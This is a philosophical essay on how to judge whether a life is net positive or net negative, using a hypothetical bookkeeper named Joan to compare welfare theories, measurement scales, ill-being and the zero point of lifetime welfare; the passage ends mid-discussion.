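# How to judge whether a life is net positive or net negative: defining and weighing positive and negative welfare

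## The question and the concepts it needs

Welfare is how well or badly things go for someone. It can be positive, zero or negative. A life is net positive if the good in it outweighs the bad for the person who lives it, and net negative if the bad outweighs the good. Philosophers have mostly treated welfare as part of value theory, the study of what is good and why, while psychologists and economists have tried to measure it by asking people how they feel or how satisfied they are.

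Joan, a hypothetical woman who keeps the accounts of a bus company, lives an ordinary life and dies at 76. For 66 of those years she is mildly content. In her fifties, an eight-year illness leaves her in pain on most days. She also has some great joys (a love affair, the birth of a daughter, a summer in Norway) that add up to about two years.

Most people would probably say that Joan had a good life, but it is less clear what would make that true. If only duration matters, her 66 years of mild contentment far outweigh the rest. If intensity matters too, the illness and the joys count for far more than their length suggests. Someone who sees mild contentment as little more than the absence of trouble might count those 66 years as zero, which leaves eight years of illness to weigh against two of joy.

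### Good for whom, and over what time

The judgement about Joan concerns what was good for her. *Better than nothing* (Brown 2023) calls this personal value and distinguishes it from whether a life is good impersonally, as a part of the world. A miserable scientist whose vaccine saves thousands has a life that is bad for her but very good for the world. The opposite may be true of a cheerful swindler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry makes the same point with a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting.

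Some philosophers have doubted that "good for" means anything. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that when I call pleasure good for me, I can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that my getting it is good, and that the words "for me" add nothing. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that Moore assumed what he set out to prove, that plain "good" is the only notion of value we need. The dispute continues, but it threatens net judgements less than it might seem to, because even on Moore's view one could ask whether the good things in Joan's life outweigh the bad things.

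Welfare can also be assessed over different lengths of time. Bramble, in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, distinguishes momentary welfare (how well someone is doing at a particular time) from lifetime welfare (how good the whole life is for that person), with days, years and other periods in between. The philosopher Eden Lin, whom Bramble quotes, observes that a typical eighty-year-old has accumulated more welfare than an infant but may be no better off now.

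A life can contain bad moments and bad things without being a bad life, but these are easily confused. Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, gives the example of Laila, who breaks her arm on a Tuesday. Her pain is a bad, meaning that it makes her life worse, but it does not follow that her life is going badly, or even that Tuesday went badly. If pleasure and pain can occur together, she might be faring well even when the arm hurts most. Woodard compares the usual confusion to having a single word for a person's assets and their overall financial position. The pain of Joan's illness was certainly a bad, but that does not settle whether the eight years, or all 76, were net negative.

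The simplest way to get lifetime welfare from momentary welfare is to add it up. If one draws Joan's momentary welfare as a curve over time, her lifetime welfare is the area under the curve, with stretches below zero subtracted. Many philosophers reject this. Bramble even thinks that lifetime welfare is the only kind there is, so that strictly speaking nobody fares well or badly at a moment and there is nothing to add up. Hersch, in *The Usefulness of Well-Being Temporalism*, thinks this dispute has little practical effect, because lifetime welfare is extremely hard to measure directly and welfare at particular times is a good enough indirect measure of it. That may well be right for public policy, but it helps less in judging one person's life, because if Bramble is correct, a sum of moments is at best evidence of whether that life is net positive.

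### Three families of theory

A theory of welfare determines what counts for or against a life. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted such theories into three kinds, and most later writers have kept his division.

Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself and only pain is bad, where "pain" covers all unpleasant experiences, not just bodily ones. In Jeremy Bentham's version, an experience counts according to its intensity and duration, and the value of a life is the total pleasure minus the total pain. The value of Joan's life would therefore depend entirely on how the years felt to her. It is hard to say what counts as pleasure, because quenching a thirst and solving a puzzle share no obvious feeling. Parfit suggested that what unites pleasures is that people want them while having them. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers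 because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric, and on Parfit's suggestion the torment was the better state for him. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you a lifetime of delightful illusions. Many people think that plugging in would be a mistake even from a selfish point of view. Another objection is that if only the total amount of pleasure counts, a long enough life as a barely sentient oyster must be better than eighty excellent human years, a conclusion some hedonists accept.

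On desire theories, what is good for us is getting what we want. Heathwood (2014), who defends the approach, adds in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that things go worse for us when we want something to be the case and it is not. Stronger desires count for more, and a fulfilled desire benefits us even if we feel no satisfaction or never learn that it was fulfilled. Economists adopted the view partly because choices reveal preferences, whereas feelings are hard to observe. There are two ways to value a whole life on this approach, and they can give different results. One adds up every fulfilled desire and subtracts every frustrated one. The other considers only what the person wants for their life as a whole. Parfit tested both with an imagined drug that is neither pleasant nor painful to take but produces, every morning, an extremely strong desire for another dose, which is always available.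 If we add up desires, the addict's life improves with each injection. Parfit found this not credible and preferred the second method, which counts the addiction as bad for the addict because the addict wishes never to have been addicted. A standing objection to both methods is that they would rate a life spent counting blades of grass as good for a fully informed person who wanted that above all.

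Objective-list theories hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Other lists include knowledge, health or autonomy, and critics ask what makes any list more than a record of its author's tastes. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, answers that most people want the real goods, find them satisfying for a long time, and miss them badly once they are gone. By that test Reichlin doubts that pleasure as such belongs on the list, though Fletcher includes it. A bigger problem for a net judgement is that Fletcher's list, as he acknowledges, covers only the positive half of welfare, and he gives no weights. Parfit suggested some bads, including being betrayed, being deceived and losing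 one's liberty or dignity, but a list of bads doesn't provide a method for weighing them against the goods.

The borders between the families are blurry. Fletcher argues that hedonism is a list with one item, and that desire theories explain why things are good for us without listing which things are. Some philosophers have proposed life satisfaction, a person's overall rating of their own life, as the basis of a fourth family; the Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) treats it as a kind of desire theory. For much of Joan's life the choice of theory makes little difference, since her great joys were pleasant, she wanted them, and love appears on many lists. The choice matters more for the years of her illness. Suppose that during those years she was reconciled with an estranged brother, which she had wanted for decades. A hedonist would count only how the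 reconciliation felt, while desire and list theories could give it much more weight.

### Why the zero has to mean something

Even if the theory is settled, a net judgement requires more from measurement than most uses of numbers in psychology do. The standard terms for types of scale come from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, gives only an order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, differences are also meaningful, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 0 to 10. On a ratio scale, such as length, zero and multiples are meaningful too.

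The zero on an interval scale is a convention, as temperature shows. Gross, in *Measurement*, asks whether a day at 20 degrees Celsius is twenty times as warm as a day at 1 degree. In Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and roughly 34 degrees, so the first seems only twice as warm. Readings below zero give absurd ratios, since a day at 20 degrees Celsius would be minus four times as warm as a day at minus 5. In Stevens's notation, one can replace any reading *x* on an interval scale with *ax* + *b* without losing information, whereas on a ratio scale one may only replace it with *ax*. Adding *b* can turn a positive reading into a negative one, which multiplying by a positive number never does.

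This is the difficulty for net judgements, which are claims about positive and negative welfare. With an ordinal scale, we can say that Joan's joys were better than her contented years and that those were better than her illness, but not whether two years of joy make up for eight of illness. An interval scale also lets us compare the sizes of the differences, but it doesn't settle whether her life was net positive. Suppose someone scores each stretch of Joan's life in equal steps from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best, then adds up the years, measuring each from whichever score represents zero welfare.

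| Stretch of Joan's life | Years | Score | Total if 5 means zero | Total if 6 means zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild contentment | 66 | 6 | +66 | 0 |
| Illness | 8 | 2 | −24 | −32 |
| Great joys | 2 | 10 | +10 | +8 |
| Whole life | 76 | | +52 | −24 |

Joan's life is the same in the last two columns. Her total is the sum of her yearly scores, 432, minus 76 times the score that counts as zero welfare. It is positive if that score is below about 5.7, her average, and negative if it is above. Her many years of mild contentment score so close to the zero point that a small shift in it affects her total more than her illness or her joys do.

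The position of the zero doesn't affect a comparison between Joan and someone else who lived 76 years, because moving it changes both totals by the same amount. It can affect a comparison with someone who lived 40 years, because raising the zero by one unit lowers Joan's total by 76 and the other person's by 40. Brown points out that comparisons of total welfare between groups of different sizes likewise have no definite meaning without a ratio scale. The zero also has to mark something real about lives, rather than being set by convention as it is on the Celsius scale, and philosophers disagree about what it marks.

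Stevens remarked that psychologists rarely worry about a true zero, because the human attributes they measure, such as intelligence, are usually well above it. Welfare is different if some lives are bad, because it can then fall below zero.

### Decisions that depend on it

People deciding whether to have a child sometimes have reason to expect that the child's life would be very hard, for example because of a grave inherited disease. They need some idea of when a life is bad for the person living it. Brown describes Annabelle, whose life is wretched and who resents her parents for conceiving her when they could have foreseen how bad her life would be. One can coherently hold that her life is bad but that being brought into existence did not harm her, so these are separate questions.

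Decisions about prolonging life concern only the part still to come. In a passage that Brown quotes, Parfit imagines someone who is dying painfully, has said goodbye to everyone, and judges that lingering on would be worse than dying. This person's life up to then could still have been splendid. The judgement is also easier to make sense of than a verdict on a whole life, because we can compare living on with the same life ending now.

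Governments and charities must also choose between saving lives and improving them. For example, a health service might have to choose between preventing the death of one person, who would then live another 40 years at a score of 6, and raising 100 people's scores by one point for a year. The improvement is worth 100 units wherever zero lies. Saving the life is worth only 40 units if zero welfare corresponds to a score of 5, but 160 units if it corresponds to a score of 2, so the better choice depends on where zero lies. The example leaves out the grief of families and much else, but including them would not remove that dependence.

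### Four questions

Joan's total depended on four choices, and anyone who calls a life net positive or net negative has made them, knowingly or not.

The scores could stand for feelings, fulfilled desires or items on a list of things that are good or bad for a person, and the illness may count quite differently under each.

Where is zero? Joan's verdict flipped when it moved by one point.

Joan's total also depends on the exchange rate between pleasure and suffering. In the table, one unit of pleasure offsets one unit of suffering. If it takes three units of pleasure instead, with zero still at 5, her total falls from +52 to +4. If it takes four, her total is −20. Some philosophers think that certain suffering is so bad that no amount of good could offset it, so no exchange rate would work.

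The table combines welfare at different times by adding up the years, so the total would be the same if Joan's illness had come at the start of her life, or at the very end with no recovery. Many people feel that the timing would have affected how good her life was.

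## What counts as positive and as negative welfare

Judging whether a life is net positive or net negative requires knowing which of its contents count as positive and which as negative. Philosophers have studied the positive side much more. In *An Introduction to Ill-Being*, Kagan (2014) complained that discussions of welfare deal almost entirely with what makes a life go well, and tacitly assume that what makes it go badly raises no special problems. Kagan called this negative side ill-being and argued that it is far from obvious how to extend even familiar theories to cover it. Others have since tried to do so, several of them in *Well-Being and Ill-Being* (2022), a volume of the journal *Midwest Studies in Philosophy*.

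### Bads and missing goods

Some things seem bad for us in themselves, not only because they deprive us of something good. In *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, Mathison (2018) imagines setting out to buy an ice cream and being stopped by excruciating back pain. He loses the pleasure of the ice cream, but the pain is clearly bad for him too. If the only bads were absences of goods, it would be hard to explain what the pain adds. It would also be hard to explain how a life could be net negative, since removing good things from a life seems at worst to bring its welfare down to zero.

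The opposite mistake is to count every missing good as negative welfare. Woodard describes Ash, who loves chocolate but one day loses his sense of taste and gets no pleasure from eating it. His life is worse than it would have been with the pleasure, but the loss adds nothing bad to it, whereas Laila's broken arm added pain to hers. At any moment Ash is missing countless pleasures. If each of them counted as negative welfare, everyone's life, including his, would be hugely negative.

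To distinguish the two cases, Woodard starts with neutral features, which make no difference in themselves to how someone's life goes overall, setting aside what they cause or prevent. A good is a feature that makes a life better than an otherwise identical life with a neutral feature in its place, and a bad is one that makes it worse. Replacing Laila's pain with a neutral sensation improves her Tuesday. Ash's joyless mouthful is already neutral, so replacing it with something neutral changes nothing.

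The definition distinguishes three levels: the features of a life, the value that those features constitute, and the overall state of the life. Laila's pain is at the first level, the ill-being it constitutes is at the second, and how her Tuesday went overall is at the third. Woodard adds that the overall state may not simply be the sum of the values at the second level. The definition also leaves open whether a life made up only of neutral features would come to exactly zero.

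Woodard admits that the test in his definition would not apply to a good whose absence always brings a bad. Tranquillity might be such a good, because if anyone who is not tranquil is to that extent disturbed, nothing neutral could replace it. Woodard could instead have defined a good as something that would lift a life above zero if the life contained nothing else. That definition would allow tranquillity to count as a good, but it would rule out the possibility that merely being alive is good or bad for us, whatever else our lives contain.

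### Pain that people don't mind

Hedonists seem to have the least trouble accounting for negative welfare, since they have always paired pleasure with pain. But once "pain" covers every unpleasant experience, including the nausea, dizziness and itches mentioned in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* (Heathwood, 2022), they need to explain what makes an experience unpleasant and why unpleasantness is bad.

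Bramble's *Passé Pains* compares two answers to the question of why pains are bad for us. On what he calls the Felt-Quality Answer, they are bad just because of how they feel. On the Attitude Answer, they are bad because we dislike them or want them to stop, which is the counterpart of Parfit's suggestion about pleasure. The main evidence for the Attitude Answer comes from people who feel pain but don't mind it. In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient with what neurologists call pain asymbolia. When they pricked her palm, she smiled, winced a little, said that it hurt, and held her hand out further. Injured patients on morphine often report that they still feel pain but no longer care about it. In everyday life, some people don't mind the pain of having their teeth cleaned, and others enjoy the burn of very spicy food and would be disappointed without it.

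The medical cases are weaker evidence than they look. *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain* (Duval and Klein, 2025) defends the standard interpretation of asymbolia against recent critics. On this interpretation, patients feel pain without its usual emotional and motivating element. A supporter of the Felt-Quality Answer can then say that the pain is no longer bad because it is no longer unpleasant. Bramble doubts this, because the wince and the words suggest that something unpleasant remained. Some lobotomy patients said that they still felt their chronic pain but that it no longer bothered them. They may have lost only the anxiety and other suffering that pain causes, which *When Pain Isn’t Painful*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, distinguishes from the pain's unpleasantness.

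The everyday cases, which most readers can check for themselves, are harder to explain away, but one can accept them without accepting the Attitude Answer. Kahane argues in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience* that even if pain is bad only when we dislike it, its badness may still be due to how it feels. In *The badness of pain*, Bradford (2020) develops a view of roughly this kind, called reverse conditionalism, on which how the pain feels explains why it is bad, but the person's attitude can cancel the badness. In a passage that Bramble quotes, Bradford notices that her hands ache from typing, finds that she doesn't mind, and concludes that she would be no better off without the ache, except that she could type faster.

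Bramble thinks that not minding a pain isn't what makes it harmless. Adults who stop minding the dentist seem to have realised that the pain was already doing them no harm. And indifference to one's own grief or loneliness may be a sign that the feeling is too terrible to cope with. He proposes instead that a pain is not bad for us in itself if it merely repeats one we have had before, so having the same kind of pain more often does not in itself make a life worse.

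If so, and if Joan's illness hurt in the same way every day for eight years, almost none of those days was bad for her in itself. They would count against her life only through effects such as despair or lost pleasures. That is very hard to believe. Bramble answers that when we imagine a long pain, we tend to imagine despair and lost pleasures too, and mistake their badness for the badness of the repetition. Perhaps we do, but it seems more likely that the later years of pain were also bad for her in themselves. Bradford's view has the less surprising result that the years when Joan minded the pain count against her life, while an ache she had come to accept does not.

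### Wanting something and not getting it

Desire theorists have usually said that what is bad for someone is a frustrated desire. Kagan objected, in a passage Heathwood quotes, that if I want something and don't get it, I have only missed an improvement. On his view I lack a good, as Ash does, but nothing bad has happened to me.

Heathwood replies by comparing two sunless days. On the first you don't care whether the sun shines, and on the second you want it to. If we assume that fulfilled desires are good for us, the first day is neutral for you, because it contains neither a fulfilled desire nor anything bad. The second day seems worse than that, and a day that is worse than neutral must contain something bad.

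Heathwood used to think that the bad was frustrated desire, but he now tentatively holds that it is getting something we are averse to. The two usually occur together, since someone who wants sun will usually also dislike cloud. To separate them, he imagines a very simple animal that dislikes the taste in its mouth but can't think of the taste being absent, and so can't want it to stop. If it is good for the animal to have a taste it wants, it is surely bad for it to have one it dislikes. Aversion is therefore more than a desire that something not be so. This argument works only if desiring something means finding it appealing. Many economists use "desire" to mean only a disposition to bring something about, and in that sense an animal that acts to get rid of a taste does desire its absence.

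A desire theorist might still count both the frustrated desire and the unwelcome fact as bad. Heathwood tests this with a case of desire without aversion. On a train, you overhear a rumour that there will be free beer. You would love one, but you won't be at all disappointed if the rumour is false, which it is. Heathwood was first inclined to call this bad for you, rather than just a missed good, but he changed his mind after considering the reverse case. He dislikes feeling his shirt label against his neck, but when he can't feel it, he is no better off than he would be if he didn't mind the feeling. If avoiding what we dislike isn't good in itself, it would be odd if missing what we would like were bad in itself. Counting both the frustrated desire and the unwelcome fact would also mean counting one cloudy day as bad twice.

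Heathwood doesn't consider the question settled, and people could reasonably judge the beer case either way. The answer makes a large difference to a net judgement, because most of us have many unfulfilled wishes that we hardly mind about, and if Heathwood is right, these don't count as negative welfare.

In *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, Pallies (2025) agrees that there are two different attitudes and tries to say what distinguishes them. One example compares two violinists playing at a party. Newbie would be thrilled to have the guests' attention but doesn't expect it. Diva takes their attention for granted and would hate to be ignored. Both are so absorbed in playing that they never find out whether anyone listened. Pallies judges that an attentive audience would be very good for Newbie but of little or no benefit to Diva, and that an inattentive one would be very bad for Diva but hardly bad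 for Newbie. A simple theory of desire can't explain the difference, since both would prefer to have the guests' attention.

On Pallies's view, which he calls hedonic subjectivism, something is good for us if we are disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for us if we are disposed to take displeasure in it. Taking pleasure in something means having a pleasant experience that represents it, so it is not enough for the thing to cause pleasure. Unlike hedonism, the view implies that the audience's attention is itself good for Newbie, even though she would feel exactly the same without it. Pallies means the view to cover only the part of welfare that depends on our attitudes, which leaves room for other kinds of goods and bads.

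One objection comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagines conscious beings called Vulcans that feel no pleasure or displeasure but pursue science and try to help those around them. If success is good for them, pleasure can't be what makes it good. Pallies answers that it is unclear what their caring would consist of. He imagines someone who hunts for rare flowers with every outward sign of enthusiasm, but whose experience is like placidly watching a film of the search. This person doesn't really care about the flowers, and Pallies asks what more a Vulcan is supposed to have. That is a fair question, but it only shifts the burden of proof. The case of the violinists gives good reason to think that attraction and aversion are different things, but weaker reason to think that both consist of pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

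### The opposite of knowledge

Objective-list theorists have to identify the bads item by item. Kagan took knowledge as his test case and asked what its opposite is. The natural answer, ignorance, would seem to make every life infinitely bad, since, as Heathwood observes, even the most learned person is ignorant of infinitely many truths.

False belief is a better candidate, although some false beliefs are reasonable. According to Mathison, Kagan settled on false belief in the face of contrary evidence, such as believing today that the Earth is a few thousand years old. Mathison infers that the mistake is worse for people who have more evidence against the belief, so denying climate change would be worse for a climate scientist than for anyone else. Thomas Hurka, whom Mathison also discusses, thinks the subject of the belief matters. False beliefs about one's own life and surroundings, such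 as those of a person in Nozick's experience machine, are a serious bad. Aristotle's mistakes about physics were much less bad for him, if bad at all.

Fletcher gave no list of bads in 2013, but in *Harmful Ignorance* (Blog of the APA, 2026) he proposes that it is bad in itself for people not to understand a terrible event in their own life or in the life of someone they love. Kevin Holding, a maintenance engineer, died when machinery crushed him at work, and his family still don't know what caused the accident. A hedonist could say that their anguish accounts for all of the harm, so Fletcher imagines a different case, in which someone you love has had a failed kidney transplant. They put it down to bad luck, but you discover that the surgeon was drunk. They feel no anguish about not knowing the cause, because they think they know it, but their ignorance still seems bad for them.

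A desire theorist could reply that people in this position want the truth and don't have it. Fletcher answers that if a frustrated desire were the whole problem, it would be just as good for them to start wanting to be ignorant as to find out what happened. Fletcher adds that we don't pity someone merely for not knowing what became of the aviator Amelia Earhart, however badly they want to know. These are good points against the frustrated-desire explanation, but the argument against hedonism depends entirely on the transplant case, and a convinced hedonist will deny that ignorance you never feel can harm you.

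Other goods may have no opposite. Mathison argues that a complete lack of autonomy has zero value, not negative value, and that slavery and indoctrination are bad for people mostly because of other things, including suffering. He thinks much of our revulsion is a response to the wrong that others do to the victims. He admits he has no answer to someone who thinks losing autonomy is itself mildly bad. Whether a failure to achieve something is itself bad depends on how one fails. In *Telic Perfectionism and the Badness of Pain*, Kauppinen (2023) compares an archer who shoots well but loses the arrow to a gust of wind with someone who has no idea how to shoot, tries anyway and misses. Kauppinen thinks the archer has only missed out on a good, but the other person's failure is itself bad for them.

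Kauppinen is a perfectionist, meaning that he thinks the items on the list are good for us because they fulfil our basic capacities. Perfectionists find it difficult to explain why pain is bad, because when an injured person feels pain, their capacity to feel is working as it should. Pain can stop us from using our other capacities, but that can't be all that makes it bad, since a headache that keeps you from studying the stars is far worse for you than a blissful massage that does the same. Kauppinen argues that pain is bad because feeling it gives us the aim of getting rid of it, and we necessarily fail in that aim for as long as the pain lasts. This seems a roundabout way to reach a conclusion that hedonists could take for granted.

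### Freedom from disturbance

All these theories assume that a life can contain positive welfare. An older tradition, with Epicurean and Buddhist forms, holds that the best experience is one free of pain, fear, boredom and other disturbance, and that adding pleasure would not improve it. Vinding (2020) collects several versions in *Suffering and happiness*, which argues against treating happiness and suffering as symmetric. Arthur Schopenhauer thought that all satisfaction is relief from some want. Christoph Fehige holds that we do no good by creating a new desire and fulfilling it, because all that matters is that no desire is frustrated. Lukas Gloor's version, tranquilism, holds that a state of mind is bad if and only if it contains a craving for change. Simon Knutsson gives perfect calm a value of zero and argues that some pleasures of pursuit are slightly negative, because striving involves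 dissatisfaction. Woodard's difficulty about tranquillity disappears on Knutsson's version, because tranquillity is itself the neutral state, with nothing better above it, and not a good that needs a neutral replacement.

Some pleasures don't seem to satisfy any want, which is a serious difficulty for this tradition. Newbie expected the guests to ignore her and didn't mind, but their attention would have delighted her. Someone entirely at ease can walk past a bakery and enjoy the smell. In both cases, the pleasure seems to improve a state that had nothing wrong with it.

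Defenders of the tradition reply, as Vinding explains, that what we call a neutral state tends to contain worry, stress or boredom. They say we overlook this discomfort, partly because we are so used to it and partly because everyone shares it, and that when pleasure relieves it, we mistake the relief for a gain. Woodard mentions evidence that people are often less aware of their negative feelings than of their positive ones, which gives this view some independent support.

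The reply probably holds for many pleasures, but the view requires it to hold for all of them. Also, the less we notice a discomfort, the less reason we have to call it unpleasant. And if someone really is free of discomfort and then feels joy, the joy seems to make them better off, and nothing in the reply shows otherwise.

### Joan's life under each theory

Some further details about Joan show the differences. She hated the pain of her illness. Her wrist ached from decades of bookkeeping, but she didn't mind. She would have loved to see Norway again, but she wasn't disappointed that she never did. Her doctor had mislaid a test result that would have revealed the illness early. Joan hated being ignorant of anything important, but she died believing that nobody could have known about the illness sooner.

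In the table, a plus means the entry is good for Joan in itself, a minus means it is bad for her in itself, and a zero means it is neither. Two signs in one cell mean that supporters of the same theory could disagree. In the desire column, "desire" and "aversion" have Heathwood's sense of finding things appealing or unappealing. The objective list includes pleasure, pain and the kind of ignorance that Fletcher describes.

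| Entry in Joan's life | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list | Freedom from disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain of the illness | − | − | − | − |
| Ache that she didn't mind | − or 0 | 0 | − or 0 | 0 |
| Never seeing Norway again | 0 | − or 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never learning of the lost test result | 0 | − | − | 0 |
| The summer in Norway | + | + | + | 0 |

Only the illness is negative in every column. The lost test result never affected how Joan felt, so a hedonist would not count it, although her friends might consider it one of the saddest facts about her life. On the first three theories, whether her life was net positive still depends on how many goods and bads it contained and how much weight the bads get. If freedom from disturbance is the best that a life can offer, no weighing is necessary, because her 66 contented years and her great joys add up to zero at most and the illness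 makes her life net negative. The same would be true of any life that included a single pain the person minded, such as a toothache.

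## Where the zero point of a whole life lies

Unless freedom from disturbance is the best that a life can offer, Joan's goods and bads still have to come to something above or below zero, and it isn't obvious which lives lie exactly at zero. Parfit wrote in 1984 that a good life is better than nothing and a bad life is worse, but Brown points out that it is hard to say what "nothing" refers to.

If a good life is defined as one that is "better than nothing", the word "nothing" can't work as it does in "Joan feared nothing". A good life would then be one that isn't better than any other life, which is true only of the worst possible life. Treating "nothing" as the name of an abstract object, such as the empty set, doesn't help, because nobody can live the empty set, and it is unclear how a life could be better than it.

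In everyday speech, "better than nothing" compares something with an unstated baseline. If a chip shop runs out of ketchup and offers you vinegar, you might say that it's better than nothing, meaning that chips with vinegar are better than plain chips. Parfit's example of the dying person works the same way, because the baseline is the person's life up to now. Parfit thought that if such judgements make sense for parts of a life, they also make sense for whole lives. But if we take away the whole of Joan's life, no baseline remains to compare it with.

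Brown wants a definition that could fix a zero for lifetime welfare. Such a definition must make every good life better than every life that isn't good, every bad life worse than every life that isn't bad, and all neutral lives equally good. The last condition is controversial because it means the slightest improvement could turn a bad life into a good one. Without it, zero would lie at two levels at once. Brown leaves open whether a definition that met all these conditions would give a real zero or only a convenient one, like setting zero degrees at the freezing point of water.

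### Better than never existing

On the most literal reading, "nothing" means never having existed, so Joan's life was good if it was better for her than never existing. *The Value of Existence* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) quotes the philosopher John Broome's 1999 argument that this makes no sense. If it were better for Joan to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no Joan for it to be worse for. The same reasoning applies to wretched lives, so if it is sound, Annabelle can't say that it would have been better for her never to have existed.

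Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015) set out this argument in *On the social and personal value of existence*. If one state is better for a person than another, the other is worse for that person. If such a comparison holds, it would hold whichever of the two states came about. Nothing is better or worse than anything else for a person who never exists. Anyone who accepts these three premises has to give up comparing lives with non-existence.

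Some philosophers try to defend the comparison between existence and non-existence by giving non-existence a value of zero. Nils Holtug argued that nothing good or bad happens to people who don't exist or to someone whose life is completely neutral, so both should be assigned zero. Broome replied that having no value isn't the same as having a value of zero. Logic has no temperature, but that doesn't make it zero degrees and colder than the ocean. Bykvist (2007), in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, agrees with Broome and adds that "neutral for Joan" can't just mean "neither good nor bad for Joan". If it did, the number 6 would be neutral for her. Worse, in a world without Joan, your toothache would be neutral for her and bad for you, and therefore better for her than for you.

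Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply more carefully that "better for" relates three things: two states of affairs and a person. States of affairs are abstract and exist whether or not they come about, but a person exists only by living. Since Joan did live, it can be true that living was better for her than not existing. If she had never lived, the person would have been missing from the relation, so it would not have been true that her non-existence was worse for her. Broome's absurd conclusion therefore doesn't follow.

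To explain the comparison, they imagine that Joan has a guardian angel who cares only about her. Living was better for Joan than not existing if the angel would prefer it for Joan's sake. They admit that "for Joan's sake" may mean "caring only about what is better for Joan", which would make the explanation circular, but they think a circular explanation can still be instructive.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it is odd that, on this combination of ideas, a good reason for a decision can stop being true because we acted on it. Suppose we are deciding whether to create someone whose life would be awful. The angel would prefer that we didn't, so never existing seems better for this person. We then decide, irrevocably, not to create them. Now the person will never exist, so on Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's account never existing is no longer better for them.

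Their own solution is to allow that things can be better or worse for people who never exist, as long as we can describe these people and the lives they would have had. On this view, if Admiral Nelson might have had a son with Emma Hamilton, and the son's life would have been a great one, it is worse for the son that he was never born. This avoids the odd result, but many people will find it hard to believe that anything is bad for a boy who never existed. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), for instance, hold in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* that people who don't exist have no interests.

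Bykvist accepts that we can't compare a life with non-existence, but he thinks a life can still be good or bad. Suppose you have to cause someone severe pain and you choose the way that hurts least. You have surely harmed them, even though no other choice would have left them better off. He thinks Annabelle's life can likewise be bad for her without being worse for her than some alternative.

Bykvist seems right that we don't need the comparison with non-existence. It also wouldn't tell us where the zero point is. Joan's angel prefers non-existence to a life of negative welfare, so she must already know which lives have negative welfare. Her only reasons for preferring one or the other for Joan would be the goods and bads in Joan's life, which we would have to weigh anyway. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say only that some level of welfare counts as equivalent to never existing. Vallentyne, in *Broome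 on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*, assumes that non-existence is exactly as good for someone as a neutral life, but he takes his account of a neutral life from Broome. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, allows that there may be no single level equivalent to non-existence, only a range of lives that are neither better nor worse than it. So this dispute affects what we may say about a world without Joan much more than it affects whether her life was net positive.

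### More good than bad on balance

Another answer is that a life is good if it contains more good than bad, so "nothing" means a balance of zero. This is roughly what most people mean by a net positive life, but it is hard to make precise. Suppose you have a pleasant evening drinking with friends and a painful hangover the next morning. The whole episode is good on balance only if the pleasure is more good than the pain is bad. Brown compares this to the claim that a brick is more hard than a pillow is soft, which has no clear meaning.

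One could simply count units of pleasure and pain. If the units are comparable, which Brown grants for the sake of argument, then 12 units of pleasure outweigh 8 units of pain. However, some hedonists think that pain counts for more than an equal amount of pleasure. If it counts double, the value of a life is its pleasure minus twice its pain.

| Life (pleasure, pain) | Pleasure minus pain | Pleasure minus twice the pain |
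|---|---|---|
| (12, 8) | +4 | −4 |
| (1, 2) | −1 | −3 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

If we judge lives by raw amounts, (12, 8) is a good life, because it contains more pleasure than pain, and (1, 2) is a bad one. But on this theory (12, 8) is worse, since −4 is lower than −3. A good life would then be worse than a bad one, which is absurd. Joan's life raises the same problem. With zero at a score of 5, it contains 76 units above zero and 24 below, yet her total was −20 when four units of pleasure were needed to offset each unit of suffering.

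One could reply that we should compare the amounts of good and bad in a life rather than the raw amounts of pleasure and pain. On this theory pleasure is what is good, but a unit of pleasure contains only half as much good as a unit of pain contains bad. So (12, 8) contains more bad than good and counts as a bad life, as it should.

Brown answers that this brings back the problem of the brick and the pillow. We still need to know what it means for some pleasure to be less good than some pain is bad. It would be circular to say it means that a life with just that pleasure and that pain would be bad overall, because we wanted to define a bad life by its balance of good and bad.

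We may be able to escape the circle by finding the exchange rate between pleasure and pain from comparisons between lives, without first deciding which lives are good. If adding two units of pleasure and one unit of pain to a life that already contains various things never makes it better or worse, then two units of pleasure offset one of pain. This works only if the result doesn't depend on what else the life contains. It also doesn't yet give us a zero point. To find out whether the pleasure and pain in (12, 8) make up a good life, we have to imagine adding them to an empty life, so we need to know whether an empty life is neutral.

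Some theories of welfare have no fixed goods and bads to balance. Brown's example is a theory on which one life is better than another if it is rational to prefer the first. Someone with a large, loving family might rationally want more time alone, while someone without friends might rationally want less. On this theory, we can't count solitude as good or bad for someone until we know about the rest of their life.

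### Better than an empty life

This suggests starting from a life that is clearly neutral and comparing other lives with it. The obvious candidate is an empty life, one with no goods or bads. On an interval scale, the minus sign in −4 is meaningful only because the last row gives a life without pleasure or pain a value of 0. The life (12, 8) is bad because it is worse than (0, 0). We can compare the two lives without saying whether the pleasure in (12, 8) is more good than its pain is bad.

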